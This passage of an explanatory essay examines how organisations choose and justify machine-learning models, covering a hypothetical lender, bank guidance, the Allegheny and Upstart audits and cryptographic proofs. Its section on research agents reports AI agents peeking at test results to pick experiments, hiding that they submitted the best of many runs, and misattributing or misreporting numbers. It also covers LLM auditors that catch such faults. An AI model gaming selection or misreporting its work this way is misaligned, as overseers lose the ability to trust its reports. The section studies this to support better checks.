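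The political experiment is only indirect evidence about model selection. The differences were small on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts are not necessarily correct. Test results also limit what a team comparing models can claim, while someone with an opinion on capital punishment may have no such limit. Still, the findings suggest that the lender's developers should write the case for and against each shortlisted model before anyone chooses one. If they know that their manager cares mostly about profit, they may write whatever supports the most profitable model. The lender could reduce this risk by having a reviewer from outside the project question the team and not naming the reviewer until the record is finished.

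In *preregistration*, researchers write down their measures and planned analysis, and deposit a dated copy, before they see any results. The lender's team might choose AUC as its main measure and list the groups it will compare. It could also commit to breaking near-ties by choosing, among all models within 0.002 of the best AUC, the one with the smallest gap in error rates between men and women. The team would then have settled its reason for preferring seed 4 to seed 3 before seeing the scores.

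The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard, only 2 did. Registration may have stopped researchers from switching to whichever outcome looked best, but other things changed too, and newer treatments may have had less room to improve on existing care.

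A registered plan also does little if nobody compares it with the final report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Researchers also sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. In 13 of the 44 cases where Liu and colleagues could tell why researchers had tried an alternative, the original analysis had proved wrong or unworkable, or a reviewer had demanded a change. A lender's plan should allow changes, as long as the team dates and explains them.

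Preregistration is harder to trust inside a company, because the team could train its models first and write the plan afterwards. To rule this out, an outsider would need proof of when the plan was written, such as a copy filed outside the company or a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a document's contents without revealing them. Even then, the team may have experimented with the same data before writing its plan.

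### When the record could become evidence

A careful record can also harm the company that keeps it. Suppose the lender's record shows that the deployed model had an AUC of 0.781 and a six-point gap in approval rates between two racial groups, while a rejected model had an AUC of 0.780 and a two-point gap. The rejected model looks like a *less discriminatory alternative*, one that serves the same legitimate purpose with smaller disparities between protected groups. Without the record, someone suing the lender would need an expert to find such a model and might never be able to show that the lender knew about it.

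Under US employment law, an employer whose hiring test disadvantages a protected group can lose a lawsuit even if the test serves a business need, if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the employer refused to adopt it. A record of how the company chose its model could help prove both points. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to keep such a record, or not to measure gaps between groups at all. Advice not to measure is more damaging, because the company would never learn that a fairer model was available. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't show how often lawyers give such advice.

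The law can keep some records confidential. In the United States, lawyer–client privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The lender could withhold its memo to the lawyers, but the other side in a lawsuit could still obtain the models' test results through discovery. US credit rules also protect certain voluntary *self-tests* for discrimination if the lender corrects the likely violations it finds. To qualify, a test must produce information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files, as when people pose as applicants to see how staff treat them. Scoring candidate models on past loans probably would not qualify.

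Privilege is a poor way to improve accountability. It might encourage the lender to write down its reasons, but it would keep them from the applicant who wants to challenge them.

A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions, could encourage disclosure instead. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and if they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an accidental violation. A similar rule could protect lenders that search for fairer models and document what they find. But a pilot's mistake is usually over by the time it is reported, whereas a lender can keep profiting from an unfair model. The rule should therefore protect lenders only if they adopt a fairer model when one is available at little cost. It could also cover only fines, so that refused applicants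 could still claim compensation.

Defenders of record-keeping can also point out that records help companies that chose soundly. In Selbst and Barocas's courtroom hypothetical, the engineer's best evidence was a documented comparison with a model the lender had not used. US courts can also punish a company that destroys relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. Even without the records, the plaintiff's experts may be able to train alternative models from the lender's data.

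These replies are least convincing for a company whose record would look bad. It may break no rule if it deletes its rejected models on the day it deploys the one it chose, before anyone complains. As long as records are voluntary, they will probably come mostly from companies with little to hide. This is a strong argument for making records compulsory, since every company would then face the same legal risk.

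### Letting software choose

The AutoML methods that Forde and colleagues hoped would help include Bayesian optimisation, in which software uses earlier scores to choose which settings to try next. This removes some opportunities for human whim, such as favouring a model because a developer spent a month on it, and the software can log every candidate automatically. But somebody has to write the objective, the formula that defines which model is best.

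Suppose the lender's software maximises AUC minus a penalty for each percentage point of difference in error rates between men and women. It finds three models:

| Model | AUC | Gap in points | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 0.001 per point | Score with a penalty of 0.004 per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.781 | 6 | **0.781** | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| Y | 0.780 | 3 | 0.780 | **0.777** | 0.768 |
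| Z | 0.774 | 1 | 0.774 | 0.773 | **0.770** |

Each model wins under one of the penalties. The developers who set the penalty have in effect chosen the model, even if they never look at a candidate. They also choose the search space, the range of algorithms and settings the software may try. If Z is a logistic regression and the developers allow only boosted trees, the software will never find Z, whatever the penalty.

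This arrangement can still improve accountability, because a formula is easier to record and question than a developer's general impression. A reviewer could ask why the penalty for one point of unfairness should be 0.001 and not 0.004. But the penalty, like the benefits office's weights, needs a record dated before the results.

### Research agents that pick their own results

AI agents go further than AutoML because they can write the code, decide which experiments to run and explain the result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to take forward or report. Both use an internal scoring step with access to test results, which can introduce selection optimism into the reported score.

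Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of twenty projects, chosen so that the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They left everything else unchanged and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored test results would have chosen as before. The table shows how often each system picked the experiments with the best and the worst training and validation results, over 200 trials per condition.

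| System and experiment picked | Original test results | Reversed test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory: best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this shift might be defensible, because a model that does well in validation and badly on the test data may have a bug, and a careful person would hesitate to pick it. But caution about bugs doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results almost half the time.

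Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could detect this and three other faults. Half of the projects it examined had the fault in question. Given only the final paper, it identified 32% of the projects that had selected results after the fact and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound projects. Given the logs and code as well, it identified 67% and wrongly flagged 27%.

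The logs clearly helped, but this error rate would still cause problems when few projects have the fault. If 100 of 1,000 projects had it, the auditor would correctly flag 67 and wrongly flag 243 others, so about four in five accusations would be false. A current model would probably do better than the one Luo and colleagues used in 2025, but no auditor can find a discarded run that was never logged.

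Newer agents still have trouble reporting their own work accurately. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 135 submissions to the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. Only 21 had passed its integrity check, and 11 of those came from GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many submissions as GPT-6 Astra had.

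Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Such errors are hard to catch in a selection record. If an agent justified a model by citing a gap of 1.7 points that came from another seed, a reviewer who searched the log for 1.7 would find it and might be satisfied. In the hand-checked sample, a simple search of this kind accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

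A stricter checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the result files. It approves the number only if the match is better than for slightly different, made-up values. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correctly attributed. But it approved only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also correct, so a failed check is a reason to look more closely but does not prove an error.

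Other evidence from 2026 is mixed:

- Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Without the selection that the task did not allow, little of the improvement remained.
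- In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers found no sign that the main agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Its helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.
- *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system with a registry of verified results. When its developers removed the registry, the number of accepted papers rose from three in ten to five in ten, but three of those five contained numbers that no measurement had produced.

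The last two results suggest that independent checks during the work can prevent many false numbers, though both come from very small samples. Even when its numbers are accurate, an agent could still be dishonest about its reasons. For example, it could correctly report that its chosen model had the smallest gap between groups and give that as its reason, when it actually chose the model for its test score.

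When software makes the choice, a reviewer can test this directly, much as Luo and colleagues did. If the agent's stated reason for choosing a model was the model's small gap, the reviewer can swap the gaps of two candidates, leave everything else unchanged and run the selection again. If the agent keeps choosing the same model, the gap was probably not the reason. The reviewer would need the same version of the agent, all the candidates' results and enough repeated runs to allow for chance, so the lender would have to keep the agent and the models it rejected.

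## How an outsider could check the choice

A reviewer can test an AI agent's stated reasons by rerunning it with altered results. That test isn't possible for the lender's model, which people chose, so an audit of their choice has to rely on what they kept. How much they need to have kept depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

### Four questions and the access they need

An auditor could ask four different things about a choice of model:

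| Question | What the auditor does | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the record complete? | Compares the selection record with the logs, and the logs with traces the team doesn't control | Record, logs, computing bills |
| Does rerunning the selection give the same winner? | Recomputes the scores and applies the stated rule | Code, settings, seeds and data, plus the rejected models or the power to retrain them |
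| Was the criterion defensible? | Questions the people who set it and compares the candidates on other measures | Documents, staff, every candidate's predictions |
| Did the team miss a better candidate? | Trains models the team didn't try | Data, power to train, fresh test cases |

Good answers to some of these questions don't guarantee good answers to the rest. The lender could keep a complete record and make a choice that anyone can reproduce, but still use a poor measure to compare the models.

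The auditor needs evidence from outside the record to check that it is complete. The lender's log lists 220 runs. If the lender's computing bill shows enough processor time for 600, the auditor can ask what the extra time was used for. A bill that matches the log is weaker evidence, because a developer could have trained more models on another machine.

The easiest way to rerun a selection is to recompute the scores from stored predictions, which catches arithmetic errors and misreported results. Running the stored models on the validation loans also confirms that the predictions came from those models. The lender deleted 219 of its models, so an auditor would have to retrain those from the logged code, seeds and data. Retraining can fail to reproduce a model exactly even if the lender has done nothing wrong, because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round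 them differently. The resulting change in the model can be slight but could still be enough to reorder thirteen models that scored within 0.002 of one another.

An auditor who retrains with new seeds is instead testing how much the choice depended on luck. In the lender's case, a different model would quite likely win, which would show that the contest was close but would not be evidence that anyone cheated.

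The auditor can show how the criterion affected the choice, for example that the model ranked ninth by AUC would have been chosen if the lender had compared the models by how many borrowers they wrongly refused. But no computation can settle whether the criterion was defensible. That requires someone at the lender to explain why AUC was the better measure and someone else to judge the explanation.

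Looking for a better model that the developer missed requires the most access, like the access an independent monitor had at the online lender Upstart. The auditor's search is also subject to selection optimism, so it needs fresh test cases. Even if the auditor finds nothing better, a better model may still exist.

### Challenge inside a bank

Few outsiders get this much access, but people inside the organisation can. American bank regulators have long asked banks to use insiders for such checks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7.

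The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centres on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They need incentives to find fault, the competence to do it and enough influence for others to act on what they find. In general, the people who validate a model should not have built it, and should neither use it nor have a stake in the verdict. The guidance suggests testing their influence by checking whether the bank has actually changed models because of their work. According to the guidance, the managers who use a model are a weaker check, since they seldom object to results that favour them.

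SR 11-7 gave unusually direct guidance on model selection. It described comparison with alternatives as "a fundamental component of a sound modeling process" and recommended that validators make such comparisons too. It called for documented evidence for all model choices, and for business managers or other decision makers to "document information leading to selection of a given model". This came close to recommending a selection record, kept by those who chose the model as well as by its developers.

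However, it did not call for banks to list or keep rejected models. Its inventory covered models in use, under development or recently retired. A bank could therefore have justified its choice of model type without mentioning the other seeds it had tried.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with a shorter one, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but asks for less:

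| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, sufficient independence, and standing to bring about change |
| Comparing alternatives | Fundamental to development, and part of validation | Something that testing "may include"; benchmarking against other models is one option in validation |
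| Documenting choices | Evidence for all model choices, and a record of what led to the selection | Validators assess and document key modelling choices |
| Independence of validators | Generally no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
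| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

The new text also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act if poor management of models leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The text still covers credit models that use ordinary machine learning, so a large bank that built the hypothetical lender's model could consult it, but an examiner could not fault the bank simply for ignoring it.

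There is a case for the change. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, reports complaints that the old guidance had worked more like fixed rules than intended, especially for small banks. Any bank may also keep its existing practices. But a validator who asks to see the rejected models can no longer cite the regulator's statement that the comparison is fundamental. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also withdrew guidance from 1997 on credit-scoring models, and they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

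Bank validators also take mainly the bank's point of view when they ask whether the criterion was defensible. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", and its examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. SR 26-2 narrows the definition to adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, wrongly refusing an applicant counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money. Neither document gives the applicant a way to see the validators' findings.

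### A rubric for outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a procedure for people outside the organisation to assess AI systems. They call it assurance because they use "audit" to mean a check that looks mainly at results after deployment and tends to be punitive. Assurance starts earlier, also examines how people built the system, and aims to help them improve it.

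The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and collects the data, documentation, models and code, which should include any code the team used to analyse its experiments. The assessor then grades each stage of the work with a rubric. The statistical modelling stage covers the types of model, the method of selecting among them and the measures used. The rubric grades process and outcome separately, on four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. A team might therefore get a good grade for comparing models carefully but a poor one for the model it chose.

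The system as a whole also gets one of four grades, and the lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This rule is sensible for model selection because a report on only the surviving model might suggest to readers that the choice had passed a check. If the lender had deleted its other candidates and logs, the assessor could give the lowest grade for that reason alone.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and asked six experts what they thought of the framework.

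The interviews revealed problems that a test of the finished model would probably have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one of its users found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. If an assessor arrives after the developers have left, there may be nobody who remembers why they chose one model over another.

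The trials did not grade any choice of model against the evidence for it, which is the step that matters most here, because Kim and colleagues did not collect the two systems' data, performance results or documentation. They present their findings as exploratory, and the experts only predicted how well the framework would work. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for such an assessment. Kim and colleagues agree that organisations currently lack the incentive, and suggest that regularly publishing assurance reports could put pressure on them.

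### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Auditors got further in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, the county has used a computer model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child neglect. The model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, and the county converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20 for staff to use.

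The developers published an account of how they chose the second version (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). They compared ordinary logistic regression with random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and LASSO, a form of regression that selects variables by using a penalty to set many of the weights to zero. Here LASSO kept 126 of 451 variables. The developers looked for accuracy in the high-risk group and similar accuracy for Black and other children, and they considered how easily the county could maintain the model. They chose LASSO, which had an AUC of 0.760 overall, 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for others. They also disclosed that they had overstated the first version's AUC because siblings could be split between the training and test data.

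The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, asked the county for data and published their audit in 2023. The county gave them the weights of several versions, three months of data from live use in 2021, and anonymised records very similar to the second version's training data. They do not list any rejected forests or boosted trees among the material they received, but they had enough to retrain the LASSO model.

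The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* also describes how the developers set the LASSO penalty. They chose the largest penalty that kept the AUC within one standard error of the best, preferring a simpler model to one that scored slightly higher.

The auditors repeated this procedure with some of the variables left out. Their model with all the variables had an AUC of 0.739, lower than the developers' 0.760, perhaps because the data had changed in the meantime, but the auditors' own models are comparable with one another. The AUC was 0.737 without any data on juvenile probation, and the same without the "ever in" variables, which record, for example, whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or eligible for public benefits. Leaving out these two groups of variables and the data on mental-health and addiction services, separately or all together, lowered the AUC by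 less than 0.01.

The differences for families were larger, though still modest. Among families with a history of juvenile probation, the share the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10% when that variable was left out. Among referrals involving five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever in" variables narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

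The audit gives good evidence that the developers could have dropped these variables with almost no loss in AUC. It does not quite establish that they missed a better candidate by their own standards, because their first criterion included accuracy in the high-risk group, and a model can lose accuracy there while its overall AUC barely changes. The ACLU also says it used these measures to examine the developers' decisions, not to recommend how they should have built the tool.

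Its most important finding for model selection is that the developers generally reported accuracy for individual children, while staff saw one result per household, based on the highest score of any child in it. In the auditors' example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the oldest child's 18 makes the whole family "high risk". Under this rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households were high risk. The distributions of children's individual scores were much more alike for the two groups.

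The developers therefore chose the model using results for individual children, although the county would apply it to households. LASSO might also have had the best results for households, but the audit does not settle this because it did not repeat the comparison with the other algorithms.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received no reply when it published. Ho and Burke reported for the Associated Press, in *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, that a county spokesman would not answer detailed questions about criticisms of the tool's data, including the ACLU's. The county defended its use of data related to disability, which it said could be "predictive of the outcomes". That can be true without contradicting the audit, because a variable may predict removal well on its own and still add almost nothing to a model that already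 contains other variables with the same information.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later published a review of research that defends the tool more fully. It cites a study estimating that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports from 10.6% to 1.8%. That study compared the tool with the county's earlier practice, when staff had no score, whereas the auditors compared it with other possible versions of the tool. The tool could be fairer than the earlier practice but less fair than another version the county could have had. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* calls it a policy decision "to choose model A instead of model B", and evidence that model A is better than having no model doesn't justify that decision.

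The developers' openness also had a drawback for them. In a footnote about the first version, they had called their cutoff for keeping variables "rather arbitrary" and based on trial and error. The audit opens with that footnote, and the Associated Press quoted it too.

### Checking a selection without seeing the models

Allegheny County could share its data and weights because it was willing to. A private lender may refuse, citing trade secrets or its customers' privacy. Cryptography offers a partial way round this. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues asked how an organisation could prove that it had applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everyone, without publishing the rule. They were writing about decisions on individual cases, but the same tools work for choosing a model. The lender could proceed like this:

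1. It writes down its selection rule, such as "highest validation AUC", with the algorithms and settings it will try. It puts this document and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and files the string with a regulator. The string is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the document but keeps it secret.
2. It commits in the same way to the training, validation and test loans.
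3. It commits to another secret number, waits for an outside body to publish a random one, and combines the two. Every random seed follows from the result, so the lender cannot pick the seeds it likes.
4. It trains its 220 candidates and commits to each one.
5. It scores them and produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. Here the proof shows that the scores are right for the committed models and loans, and that the deployed model comes first under the committed rule.
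6. When it refuses an applicant, it can prove that the refusal came from that model.

Commitments take a fraction of a second, but proofs are much slower. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 test cases. The proof took 250 seconds to make and about 16 seconds to check. At that rate, proofs for 220 such trees would take about 15 hours. The lender's proofs would take a different amount of time, because each of its boosted models would contain many trees, usually much smaller ones, and it has 10,000 validation loans. The time would probably be manageable for one important model.

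Proofs have quickly become faster to generate. Proving one prediction by VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 15 million parameters, took 88 seconds with a system called zkCNN in 2021 and 2.2 seconds with zkPyTorch in 2025. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, a proof with zkLLM took just under 15 minutes in 2024.

The steps above do not prove that the candidates came from the committed loans and seeds. To show that, the lender would also have to prove the training, which takes far more computation. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take more than a month, and training usually takes many passes. Newer systems may be faster, but proving the training of hundreds of neural networks would still require an enormous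 speedup.

*Hardware attestation* takes much less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor then signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key that its manufacturer built in. Laminator, a system from 2024, uses such signatures to back up the claims on a model card. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the method to testing, so that an audit can run without the developer revealing its model or the auditor revealing its test questions. In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chip, the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. If the slowdown for training were similar, the lender could run its whole search this way.

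But an attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and equipment that costs less than $1,000. The lender has physical access to its own servers, so an auditor would have more reason to trust an attestation from a machine in somebody else's building.

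Both methods make it easier to check that the stated rule produces the stated winner, but neither can show that the lender trained no other candidates. The lender could train 2,000 models in private, learn which settings work best on the validation loans, and only then commit to a search of 220 models that includes those settings. If the procedure chose the random seeds, the lender would have less precise control over the result but could still influence it. The lender could also file several commitments with different rules and later open only the one whose winner it prefers. A regulator could prevent this by accepting only one commitment per project. It could also make private training less useful by having someone else hold the validation loans until the lender has committed to its candidates.

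A proof also does not show that the data are accurate. If the lender marked some repaid loans as defaults before committing to the data, the proof would still verify. Because a zero-knowledge proof hides the models, an auditor who has only the proof cannot look for a better model. If a regulator can inspect the models in confidence, commitments and an ordinary rerun would give it most of the same assurance for much less money, and it could ask further questions.

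A proof also doesn't show whether the criterion was a good one. Allegheny's developers could have given a valid proof that the LASSO model ranked first under their rule, even though they had measured accuracy for individual children and the county's staff would see a single result for each household.

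## Comparing the chosen model with a less discriminatory one: the Upstart case

A lender can prove that its model ranked first under its own selection rule and still have passed over one that was nearly as accurate and refused fewer Black applicants. From 1977 until 2026, federal credit regulations gave people a legal basis to challenge that choice. Between 2020 and 2024, the online lender Upstart let outsiders use its data to look for such an alternative. They found one that they thought a court might require, but they disagreed with Upstart about how much accuracy a lender must give up.

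### The three-step test

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a practice which looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax describes the test for disparate impact in three steps:

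1. Does the model disproportionately disadvantage a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, could another model serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove the first and third points and the lender the second.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants. The *adverse impact ratio*, a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, is 51/60, or 0.85. The lender can pass the second step by showing that its model predicts default. But suppose one of the twelve runners-up, with an AUC of 0.780 compared with the chosen model's 0.781, would have approved 60% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95. While the first two steps concern only the model in use, at the third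 the lender has to explain why it needs the extra 0.001. Since many models usually perform about equally well, a plaintiff with access to the data has a good chance of finding a less discriminatory alternative like this one.

The law has never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparities, so a lender cannot tell from it whether a loss of 0.001 in AUC is too much. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to allow a practice with a disparate impact only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with smaller disparities. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", though one explained that this meant comparable, not identical. The housing department, HUD, rejected that phrase in 2013 and asked only whether another practice "could" serve the same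 interests. The bank regulators' 1997 guidance on credit scoring, since withdrawn, referred to a "comparably predictive" variable.

### The agreement

Upstart runs a website where people apply for loans from its partner banks. Its model predicts the chance that a borrower will default or repay early, and its software turns these predictions into an interest rate. If the rate is above the maximum at every bank that would otherwise consider the applicant, Upstart refuses the application.

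The model also uses information about education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a sample graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more for a loan than a graduate of New York University (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to ask about its practices.

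Upstart then stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Nobody tested what difference these changes made, because the outside testing covered only the revised model.

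In December 2020 Upstart signed an *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a racial-justice organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The agreement appointed Relman Colfax as independent monitor, assisted by a machine-learning firm and a statistician. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work and provide the data the monitor needed. It could withhold source code and details of its algorithms unless the monitor decided the tests required them. The monitor had the final say on what its reports contained, but could not publish Upstart's specific test results.

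The agreement gave the monitor's advice more force than the advice from most audits has. Upstart promised to adopt every recommended alternative within a commercially reasonable time, and in return the two organisations promised not to sue it over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused, the organisations could only end the agreement and regain their right to sue, because all sides had given up the right to enforce its terms in court, except those on confidentiality.

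The parties also left open the central question of how closely an alternative had to match the original model's predictiveness. Under their agreement, the monitor was to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but they did not define a threshold.

The monitor published its first report in April 2021, followed by the Second Report (2021), the Third Report (2022) and the Fourth Report (2024). Under the agreement, reports were expected every four months. Safeguards for confidential data may explain part of the delay, since the monitor said they made testing much slower than it would be inside a company. The monitor built a copy of Upstart's model, searched for alternatives to the copy, and then checked promising ones in Upstart's own system.

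### Proxies and approvals

Upstart's model doesn't use race, but a variable can act as a *close proxy* for race if it helps the model only, or mostly, because it is correlated with race. Regulators treat the use of a close proxy as disparate treatment, so a business reason does not excuse it. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables did predict whether a borrower was at least 62, which is common in credit data because older people have longer credit histories. This correlation with age did not account for most of the variables' usefulness to the model, but Upstart still agreed to cap some of them to make it harder for the model to identify older borrowers.

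A model like Upstart's combines variables internally, and two variables that are harmless on their own might together act as a proxy. The monitor's tests could not detect this, so the monitor did not claim to have ruled proxies out.

The results on approvals were less favourable. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record applicants' race, so the monitor estimated it from surname and neighbourhood. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. In data from early 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. The same was true of data from late 2021 and early 2022. Differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold for every group.

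The agreement kept the exact ratio for Black applicants confidential, so readers of the public reports cannot tell whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The monitor also compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, and noted that a gap in unadjusted rates is not unusual and does not prove a violation. It had a good reason not to adjust, because if a lender's risk score itself disadvantages a group, comparing only people with equal scores would hide the problem.

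The threshold of 0.90 is stricter than the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in employment law, which uses 0.80. Using a threshold also made alternatives easier to accept. In the Second Report, the monitor described a hypothetical alternative that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against harming any group would have excluded it. Under the threshold, the small drop for women did not matter because their ratio stayed well above 0.90.

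### The search for an alternative

The monitor concentrated on the core model that predicts default and early repayment. Its software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, leaving some out each time. It then tuned the hyperparameters, retrained the model, and measured its error and its effect on each group. The monitor would recommend an alternative only if it met five conditions:

1. Its performance was not meaningfully worse than that of the baseline model, the one Upstart was using.
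2. It passed the usual checks for a sound model.
3. It did not create a new significant disparity for another protected group.
4. It did not make an existing significant disparity worse.
5. It did not predict risk meaningfully less accurately for some other protected group.

If several alternatives passed, the monitor could prefer the one that brought affected groups closest to the number of approvals they would have had at the comparison group's approval rate. The monitor also required the improvement to be statistically significant, meaning too large to be a likely result of chance, but set no minimum size for it.

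Most candidates failed because they were too inaccurate or did not reduce the gap. The Third Report compares the baseline with two candidates that remained. The error figures are in points on a confidential Upstart scale, where lower is better.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
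| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Finding borrowers who default | About the same | Misses more, but makes fewer false accusations |

Upstart would have earned more from either alternative, because it receives a fee for each loan. The banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the cost, and Upstart depends on their money. The result of the third step therefore depends partly on whose business needs count.

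The profit estimates probably exaggerate the cost. The monitor calculated them as if the baseline's predictions were correct, and so treated any lower rate offered by an alternative as a mistake. In a check on borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. Upstart's data also couldn't show whether the people it had refused would have repaid.

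The monitor concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2. It rejected Model 4 as too inaccurate but thought Upstart could have considered that model. Selection may also have inflated Model 2's measured improvement for Black applicants, since it was the largest among many candidates within the accepted range of error. But the comparison included 100,000 applicants, so luck probably added little to the measured improvement.

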